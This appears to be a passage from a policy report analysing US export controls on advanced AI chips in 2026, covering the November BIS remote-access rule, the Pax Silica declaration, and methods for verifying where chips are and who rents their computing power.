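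**Detecting a breach** is difficult even with an established inspectorate. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while it belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors to its declared sites. The inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether monitoring AI computing can work at a cost that governments and their citizens will accept.

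**Credible exclusion** looks like the weakest premise. Belfield makes a good argument that governments that regulate their own AI companies will not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercuts them with lax rules. But chip sellers lose a country's orders as soon as it is excluded, while the harm from one lax country is uncertain and falls on everyone. In clubs that decide by consensus, a single member can also protect a friendly country from exclusion.

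Members could make penalties automatic instead of voting on each one. For example, if a country blocked inspections for 60 days, its chip imports would stop until the members agreed to resume them. World Trade Organization legal rulings similarly take effect unless every member objects. A powerful member could still ignore the rule, but it would have to break the agreement openly instead of just failing to vote.

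### What governments have signed

No agreement in force at the end of 2026 gives a country a legal right to American AI chips in return for stated commitments, though several include parts of such an arrangement.

Malaysia made the clearest promise about export controls. In its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, it undertook to align itself with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. The agreement could not enter into force until both governments had completed their domestic procedures. Malaysia mainly obtained better tariff treatment, not a right to chips, and in November 2026 BIS added it to the countries that need a licence. Cambodia accepted a similar clause on the same day and is still in Country Group D:5. Neither agreement provides access by treaty, because the export-control commitments do not come with access to chips.

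The Gulf arrangements are closer to a bargain over chips, though neither is a ratified treaty. In the framework of May 2025, the Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent diversion and make investments. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with Washington in November 2025, the same week the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain. The Emirati framework led to the licence-free access described earlier, but BIS can still change the terms by regulation.

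**Pax Silica** is the closest thing to a club. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The first signatories were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including the EU, which joined in June according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Some news reports give a figure of 35, which is the number of signatories to a separate statement on AI opportunity.

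The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, and recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies. The text has no chip quantities, inspections or penalties. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) divide any compute governance regime into rules, enforcement and verification, which they compare to a tax code, tax collection and an audit. Pax Silica has the beginnings of rules, but no enforcement or verification.

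The declaration is not legally binding either. According to Euronews (2026), the European Commission confirmed this with the State Department before signing, after France and other members asked whether it would limit the EU's freedom over export controls. Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission also planned to seek confirmation of an American commitment to supply advanced chips without export restrictions. A buyer would want that kind of guarantee from a treaty, but the declaration does not contain it. The non-binding form did allow the EU to join without the European Parliament's consent (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

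Membership may still help a government politically. When the Emirates signed in January 2026, an Emirati minister told The National that signing confirmed the country as a trusted partner and brought structured access to technology that many countries lack (*UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*, 2026). BIS eased its chip rules for the Emirates six months later, but the military support described earlier explains this at least as well. The Commerce Department had also approved chips for the Emirates' G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain before Pax Silica existed. In January, Saudi Arabia was in early talks to join, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) did not list it as a member in June.

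One planned benefit, a scheme called Pax Pass, comes closer to a reward for members. It would give partners' AI goods faster, pre-approved handling in Panama, with checks on the cargo. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, thinks the scheme's live tracking could help enforce export controls on chips. But the second phase of Pax Pass would include Indonesia, which had not joined, so even this benefit would not be reserved for members.

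On 15 November 2026, ten participants also signed the San Francisco Declaration. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) defines the sensitive technologies that the signatories want to protect, including any whose illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a military advantage. It also provides for working groups, including one on security. A common definition could be a first step towards common controls, but the declaration adds no terms for access to chips.

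Singapore and the Emirates were among the ten. The next day, according to National Law Review, BIS released the rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore. Holland & Knight notes that the rule also restores a licence requirement for the Emirates, except for deals among preapproved companies. The rule prevents chip designers based in Israel, a founding signatory, from qualifying as "authorized" designers, whose chips are exempt from some of the new licensing requirements. Designers in Taiwan can qualify, although TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reports that Taiwan attended the June summit as a non-signatory.

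## Is the US rule of November 2026 a list or a compliance test?

The rule that introduced the licence requirement for Singapore, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, came into force on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public had commented on it. Most of it works as a country list, but it also contains a test of what data centres do with their chips and a much vaguer test of how well five governments police chips.

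National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways a Chinese company could still get computing power when it could not buy the chips, all of which the rule addresses. The company could rent time in a foreign data centre, have chips diverted through a third country, or design its own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them.

| Provision | What decides access | Design |
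|---|---|---|
| Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | The chip's destination | Fixed country list |
| Review of those applications | Partly the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS | Country test with no stated pass mark |
| Exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries | The parent company's nationality, if the seller reports each month | Fixed list with a reporting condition |
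| Exemption for preapproved buyers in the Emirates | The company's name on a BIS list | List of companies |
| Control on data centres that serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau | How much computing power they provide to those companies | Company test |
| Limits on chips from foreign designers | The designer's location and parent, or individual approval | Fixed list with company approvals |

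The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will run the rule, but according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the arrangement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

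### Five countries, judged case by case

A seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. BIS's stated reason is an "unacceptable risk of diversion". According to Legal 500, the licence requirement now covers about 45 countries.

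BIS has not published a measurement behind its choice of these five countries. National Law Review reports a pattern that may explain four of them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. That is a sensible warning sign, but it could also describe a country that is good at attracting data centres, and it doesn't explain why Brazil was chosen.

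BIS has no default answer when a seller applies. According to National Law Review, officials will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. The last two are the kind of conduct CoCom's officials looked at in the 1980s. If Malaysia started inspecting warehouses and answering American requests promptly, an application for a data centre in Johor should have a better chance.

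Nobody outside the government can tell how much these factors improve a country's chances of approval, because BIS has given them no weights and set no minimum for any of them. The stated policy would allow officials to approve every application from a country with poor controls because of a diplomatic deal, or to refuse a country with good controls because of a single large smuggling case.

The five countries also get less favourable terms than many of those already on the list. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that BIS still presumes approval for countries in groups D:1 (national security) and D:4 (missile technology). Singapore is in neither group and gets no such presumption. Treatment therefore no longer follows the EAR's older ranking of countries, which may make sense if BIS now worries more about where chips leak than about what the host government might do with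 them.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. In the rule, BIS also warns all governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also blacklist the companies and people involved, or temporarily ban exports to them. BIS does not define tolerating evasion, so it is unclear whether the term covers a government that lacks the staff to catch smugglers or only one that knows about them and does nothing.

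### Buyers who escape the country requirement

Sellers need no licence for American-owned buyers in the five countries, but they have to report each sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The first reports, on sales made in November, were due on 1 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

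If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each order 2,000 H100s for data centres on the same street in Johor, the American company's supplier ships the chips and files a report. The Malaysian company's supplier applies for a licence and waits, even if the Malaysian company has stricter security and customer checks. BIS has a fair reason to treat the two differently, because it can reach the American parent more easily if something goes wrong, but that reason is based on the companies' nationality.

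The monthly report is also a weaker safeguard than the one it replaced. Under the data centre programme of 2024, approved companies had to tell BIS every six months which chips they still held. The new report records what a seller delivered, so it would not show whether the chips later left Johor.

The Emirates keep the exemption for cleared companies that BIS created in July 2026. It applies only if the recipient and every end user appear in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Other shipments to the Emirates need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant. According to Legal 500, the clearance does not override the new control on data centres. G42 can receive chips without a licence but still need one to rent a large cluster to a company from Beijing.

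The rule restricts companies that design their own chips by regulating the foundries that make them. Foundries have to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre processors. BIS has removed two ways of overcoming that presumption when the designer, or its parent, comes from a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five new ones. Such a designer generally needs to be "authorized", a status open only to companies from certain countries, or "approved", which BIS decides company by company. This stops a Chinese firm from getting around the chip ban by sending its design to a foundry abroad, but it applies equally to a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese connection.

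### Counting to 12 million

The control on data centres applies in every foreign country, including close allies. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group. BIS reviews these applications case by case, and no licence exception applies.

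National Law Review converts the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP into numbers of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. That is 95 servers with eight chips each, or about $19 million of H100s at $25,000 each. With newer chips, the number falls to 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Three of Nvidia's GB300 racks stay just below the threshold, at about 11.7 million, and four exceed it. The threshold is less than half of the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly ceiling for small orders.

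A cluster of that size is far too small to train the largest models quickly. If each H100 does 1,000 trillion operations a second, half its top speed, 758 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. The cluster could still run finished models for many users, fine-tune them or train smaller ones. BIS gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for the control, which may explain why it chose such a low number.

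Splitting the chips among several buildings does not avoid the threshold if the buildings work together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. Suppose an operator has three linked sites that rent chips to Chinese companies:

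| Site | H100s rented to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | 400 | 6.3 million |
| Kuala Lumpur | 250 | 4.0 million |
| Jakarta | 200 | 3.2 million |
| All three | 850 | 13.5 million |

Each of the three sites is well below the threshold, but together they exceed it, so the operator's supplier needs a licence. If the sites really ran separately, none would trigger the control.

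The law firm Katten describes the limit as covering computing power provided to "a" company from a restricted country, whereas Legal 500 and A&O Shearman write of "companies". If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, it is under the limit if the firms are counted separately and over it if they are counted together. National Law Review's quotation from the rule also uses the plural, and a cautious operator would add all such customers together.

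Counting chips by data centre leaves a gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without any operator crossing the threshold. It could easily run copies of a finished model at all ten sites. It would struggle to train one large model across them, and connecting the sites might make them "linked".

The EAR's definitions of exports, re-exports and in-country transfers do not cover chips that stay in the United States, so National Law Review concludes that the control does not apply to computing power rented from an American data centre. A Chinese customer that needs a licensed supplier in Frankfurt may therefore not need one in Virginia. WilmerHale, however, finds no exception to the data centre control for foreign sites that American companies operate.

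The rule has one exemption based on use. Data centres may exceed the threshold if the Chinese customer uses the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. For example, a Chinese online shop could rent 2,000 H100s to decide which shoes to show each visitor. It would lose the exemption if it also used them to write product descriptions, because the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

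### What sellers have to know

The control depends on the seller's "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. Sellers already had to follow up on warning signs, but BIS now also expects them to obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers. These checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone based in Macau or a D:5 country.

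If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, BIS treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. Suppose a German data centre orders 5,000 H100s from a server builder but says that its contracts forbid it to discuss its customers. Unless the builder finds other evidence that resolves the doubt, it must apply for a licence or turn the order down.

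Operators also have to check who their customers serve. A Singaporean AI company that rents chips in Germany counts towards the threshold if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask about their customers' customers.

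This part of the rule comes closest to compliance-based access. The threshold is public, a data centre can change its conduct to stay below it, and the people with the most to gain from a sale have to collect the evidence. The presumption will also catch some honest operators, since a seller may be unable to tell a data centre with a confidentiality clause from one that is hiding a Chinese tenant. The presumption's burden should shrink as operators write disclosure into new contracts.

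The test measures only how much computing power goes to customers from restricted countries. Good locks, vetted staff and accurate chip counts do not affect the result. Passing the test also does not remove the separate country requirement, so a company in Malaysia that rents nothing to China still needs its supplier to get a licence.

### Services that were already running

A data centre needs a licence if it takes on too much Chinese business after its chips arrive, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. That applies even if the owner or operator had no part in the original import. Sellers that ship chips without a licence must now notify the recipient of this duty.

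Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain the licence, not just apply for it, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Comments are open until 19 January, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the comment period does not delay anyone's duty to comply.

The consequences of missing the deadline are unclear, because the rule refers only to "future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that the rule also leaves open what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer, and which factors BIS will use to decide. Katten found that the rule contradicts itself on recommender systems. The regulation exempts them, but the introduction to the rule gives existing operators 90 days and then requires a licence.

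In BIS's view, some of these services may have been illegal all along. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China or another restricted country. BIS now says this requirement has always covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the buyer or remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

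The two controls cover different data centres. A site with 100 H100s that rents 60 to a Beijing company is far below 12 million TPP, but the Beijing company is its main user, so the 2023 control applies. A site with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to the same company falls only under the new control.

National Law Review objects that BIS has in effect made a ban retroactive. Companies had some reason to think that renting was legal, because BIS first took its earlier view of cloud services in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls the new claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS's reading is fairly natural for a data centre built and filled for a single Chinese tenant, but much harder to defend for an operator whose Chinese customers happened to grow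 from 40% to 60% of its business after the chips arrived.

### Whether BIS can regulate a service

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether that power covers everything in the rule.

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists the Senate version's sponsors as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The bill had not become law when BIS issued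 the rule. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted new powers if it already had them, although an agency may support a bill just to put an existing power beyond dispute.

BIS's legal case is strongest for new sales, where it regulates the shipment of a chip and asks what the buyer will do with it, as it has long done for military uses. The case is harder to make for chips already abroad, because BIS has to argue that a new rental contract "transfers" a server that has not moved or changed owner. The 90-day requirement looks weakest, because WilmerHale cannot identify which prohibition in the EAR the required licence would lift.

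The bill would strengthen the later steps. It could also close the gap for data centres inside the United States, since Tang and Tran describe it as an attempt to clarify BIS's authority over foreign access to American-hosted computing power. Without the bill, a foreign operator might challenge the rule or ignore it. Few operators that plan to buy more Nvidia chips are likely to do either, because BIS can restrict their next order however a court might rule on earlier ones.

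### What a compliance tier would still need

The rule already treats countries at several levels, from licence-free trade to a presumption of denial. BIS has not given countries a way to move between levels through good conduct.

Suppose Singapore spends two years improving its controls. It completes every inspection that BIS requests, accounts for nearly all its imported chips and prosecutes the smugglers it finds. BIS may then approve more of its applications. But Singapore cannot show that it has met a standard, because the two factors that concern its conduct have no published criteria. BIS could fix this by stating, for example, what share of inspections a country has to complete and how many chips may be missing.

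The rule also sets no timetable for review, so Singapore doesn't know when to expect a decision. Its officials would have to ask for reconsideration, with no assurance that anyone in Washington would have time for it. A yearly review would at least give them a date to prepare for, and it would force BIS to look at countries that had become worse as well as those that had improved.

Finally, the rule sets out how the Secretary can add a country to the list and how BIS may punish one, but not what would entitle a country to leave. Removal could happen in stages. After a good first review, BIS could give Singapore the presumption of approval that the Emirates have, and later exempt individual Singaporean companies in the same way. Both arrangements already exist in the regulations, but there is no public test for getting them.

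## Can compliance be checked?

To move Singapore up a tier for good conduct, BIS would have to know whether Singapore's data centres still hold the chips they imported, who owns the data centres and who rents their computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rely on officials being able to detect diversion and check on buyers after a sale, but do not provide a way to do either. A treaty has the same problem, since its members can punish only the breaches they find.

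### Ten checks and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that could be in use within about a year. Some locate chips, some identify the buyers, and some determine what the buyers do with the computing power.

The effectiveness ratings assume three kinds of opponent: state-backed organisations, firms that buy through shell companies, and brokers who exist to supply forbidden customers. A check rates high if all three would find it hard to evade, medium if a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and low if even a moderately resourced one could. The intrusiveness rating depends on how much access the check needs to buildings or private data.

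| Check | How it works | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location:** shipping documents | Auditors trace a random sample of chips on paper, from factory to data centre | Low | Not invasive |
| **Location:** site inspection | Inspectors visit and read serial numbers | High | Invasive |
| **Location:** remote video | Inspectors watch the servers through installed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, at set-up only |
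| **Location:** guided video tour | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor directs | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| **Location:** return request | The owner sends randomly chosen chips to a US embassy at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| **Location:** signal timing | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | High | Not invasive |
| **User:** enhanced customer checks | The seller traces the buyer's owners and screens them against blacklists | Medium | Not invasive |
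| **User:** audit of customer checks | An auditor confirms that the seller did them properly | Medium | Not invasive |
| **Use:** line-of-business check | An auditor compares the declared use with the customer's known business | Low | Not invasive |
| **Use:** computing audit | An auditor adds up the computing power each customer received | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results. The high rating for signal timing looks generous, because the method works only once a chip is installed and online. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggling typically happens before then, in transit. A chip that never comes online would still be a warning sign, but only if someone keeps a register of which chips should be where.

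Owners can also deceive inspectors, as US prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, so Avellar and Grunewald would combine several checks.

### Timing a chip's reply

An advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. In a timing check, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes.

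Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply gives very little information about the chip's location. If a chip next door to the server takes 40 milliseconds to reply because the network is congested, the delay shows only that the chip is within about 4,000 km.

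Which countries a 10-millisecond reply rules out depends on where the server is. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, whose coast is nearly 2,000 km away, but it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. If the server is in Hanoi, the same reply does not rule out China, because Shenzhen is less than 900 km away.

Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. If an honest owner kept the chip in Haiphong, about 90 km from Hanoi, light would take 0.9 milliseconds to make the round trip through a straight cable. Detours in the cable and network equipment could easily add more than the remaining 0.5 milliseconds, and the chip would then fail the test.

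More landmark servers would help, since each one sets a separate limit on how far away the chip can be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the price of 100 to 500 H100s.

Even a dense network may not detect a short move across a border. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Johor Bahru and Singapore are separated by a strait about a kilometre wide, so timing could not reliably show a server's move between the two cities, even though the move would need a licence.

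A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. He treats this as a reason to reject location tracking, but it seems a better reason to add checks on users, because having a chip in Shenzhen when it should be in Singapore is a breach whoever is using it.

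### Checking 60 serial numbers

An inspector can detect missing chips at a data centre by checking a random sample of the serial numbers that should be there. Suppose a site in Malaysia should have 20,000 chips, but 5% of them, or 1,000, are missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being present, so the chance that 60 are all present is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. The inspector will therefore find that at least one chip is missing about 95% of the time, provided the items inspected are genuine. The size of the site makes almost no difference, so 60 checks would work about as well for 100,000 chips if the same share were missing.

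The share of chips missing matters far more. If 1% are gone, 60 checks have a 45% chance of finding a gap, and the inspector needs about 300 to get back to 95%. At a site with 100,000 chips, that 1% is 1,000 chips, worth about $25 million at the H100's price. A theft of the same number of chips is easier to miss in a larger data centre because it is a smaller share of the total.

If an inspector checks 60 serial numbers and finds one chip missing, the share missing from the whole data centre could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. The chip may also have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, and the centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If an honest data centre forgot to record a year of replacements at that rate, an inspector checking 60 serial numbers would find at least one chip missing about one time in four.

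An inspector needs an up-to-date inventory of the chips at a site. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show what a site received over the years, not what it should still have. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The 2024 data centre programme required them until BIS abolished it in November 2026.

Return requests use the same arithmetic, but inspectors don't have to travel. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or consulate. A chip that had already gone to China would be hard to bring back in time. BIS could lend out replacements, and losing 60 chips would hardly affect a site with 20,000. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can identify chips, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such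 as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Who is renting, and how much

Checks on buyers work best before a sale. The seller collects the names of the company's owners and directors, its addresses and its plans for the chips, then uses commercial software to look for links to blacklisted organisations. The software can miss links if its ownership records are wrong or incomplete, and a customer that passes can be sold to a new owner a month later. The November rule also calls for evidence that data centres check their own customers, and someone would have to verify that evidence.

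A computing audit covers how chips are used after they are sold. The cloud company calculates a customer's total computation by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed in use and the number of seconds. If a customer rents 500 H100s for 30 days and uses 40% of their top speed, the total is about 10²⁴ operations, roughly the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

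BIS's threshold is based on aggregate TPP, however long the customer keeps the chips. Those 500 chips total about 7.9 million, well below the 12 million at which the November rule applies. An auditor enforcing the US rule therefore has to know how many chips each restricted customer can use at one time, while one enforcing that treaty has to add up the chips' computation over months. In either case, a customer could spread its orders among several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that these companies should share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

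A treaty on training also needs tools that are less mature. In research that Ansari reviews, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only in data centres that cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work. Meters built into the chip would be harder to fool, but might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. An access tier for Malaysia could start sooner, because it mostly requires knowing where the chips are and who is renting them.

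### A dozen officers abroad

BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers and uses in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) counts 12 of those officers in June 2025, which works out to about 135 checks each in a year. Besides chips, they had to cover every other kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

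The number abroad had hardly changed by November 2026. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reports that BIS had fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas. Two former officials said three or four agents at a time had been serving as bodyguards for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department acknowledged temporary assignments, citing threats against him. It said it had increased the number of agents but gave no figures. The department's inspector general opened a review of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

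Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions. These include 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The request was still pending in late November 2026. If Congress approved it, the extra officers abroad could do about 5,400 more checks a year at the 2025 pace.

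Hiring more staff will take time. GAO found that BIS, which had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, had no long-term workforce plan, so more money alone would not help it decide where it needs people. Tips from insiders would be a cheaper source of evidence. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

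### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the routine work. No such system exists yet. The auditors would inspect data centres, direct video tours and review sellers' customer checks, then upload reports in a standard format. BIS's software would compare those reports with licences and shipping records and flag any large buyer that had no report. BIS officials would then concentrate on the high-risk cases.

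This would use BIS's few inspectors better. It could also avoid some diplomacy, because a seller can require access for an auditor as a condition of sale, while American officials often need the host government's help. But if the seller or the data centre picks and pays the auditor, strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones.

BIS could limit that problem by repeating some of the inspections itself. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes one site in ten. If BIS repeats 20 of the auditor's inspections, chosen at random, it has about an 88% chance of visiting at least one wrongly passed site. Withdrawing accreditation from auditors who miss obvious gaps would give the others a strong reason to be careful. BIS could also choose the auditor for each site and charge the owner a standard fee.

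### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify an advanced chip's location before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

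The bill leaves the choice of method open. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, describes periodic site audits as one option, which would suit data centres that are cut off from the internet. The group also claims, in its paper *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for decades, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not done so by 5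 December.

Nvidia moved first, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Operators can use the software to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to continue its own checks at customers' sites.

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about an eighth of the H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia shipped in a single quarter of 2024. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's new GPU fleet intelligence platform*, the software can monitor H100s and H200s, but it can cryptographically verify the identity of only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that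 the company has disclosed no penalties for operators that don't comply.

Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it may lose a customer each time it finds a diverted chip. BIS could reduce its reliance on the company by requiring the software to send signed results directly to an outside auditor.

### Grading a whole country

Checking individual sites in a country is not enough to judge whether the country complies. After missing Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA began to consider a much broader range of information about each state and to adapt its inspections to fit.

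Published indices try to grade countries' export controls in a similarly broad way. The best known is the Peddling Peril Index, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. It ranks about 200 countries and territories on their controls over goods that can help make weapons. It scores five areas: international commitments, legislation, the ability to monitor and detect trade in these goods, the ability to stop the financing of weapons proliferation, and enforcement.

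These are sensible things to look at, but they do not measure how many AI chips a country loses. Singapore has had a law on strategic goods since 2003 and Malaysia since 2010. These laws should raise both countries' scores on legislation, yet BIS put both on its list in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion. Such scores may still be useful, since Singapore and Malaysia import a lot of chips and so could have more smuggling than a country with worse controls and fewer chips.

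A proper test would compare each country's score with the share of imported chips that go missing. Nobody has a reliable figure for that share, because undetected smuggling does not appear in the records. A general index may also miss remote access. For now, an index could help BIS decide which countries to look at first, but it would be a poor basis for denying a country chips.

### Two ways to get a country wrong

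A compliance test can pass a country that leaks chips or fail one that does not. Suppose 10 of 50 buyer countries leak chips, and the test classifies 80% of each group correctly. It would pass two of the 10 leaky countries and fail the other eight, but it would also fail eight of the 40 that don't leak. If BIS punished every country that failed, half of those punished would have done nothing wrong.

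Raising the pass mark would catch more countries that let chips leak, but it would also punish more countries with sound controls. The two errors also harm different people. If BIS trusts a country that leaks, chips reach China and are very hard to recover. If it punishes a country with sound controls, honest buyers wait or go without, and that country's government learns that good controls bring no reward.

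Something like the second error can already happen to companies. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told the trade publication CRN that the November rule was affecting honest customers who had passed proper screening. He worried about "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Rudometkin sells chips there, so he has an interest in easier rules, but he also said his company would adopt Nvidia's software if that helped customers get approval.

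A bad grade could first lead to more inspections, and a country would lose access only if inspectors found that chips were missing. In the example above, BIS would inspect 16 countries and could clear many of the eight sound ones before they lost any trade. The delay would give smugglers in the other eight more time, so BIS might limit new orders until the inspections ended.

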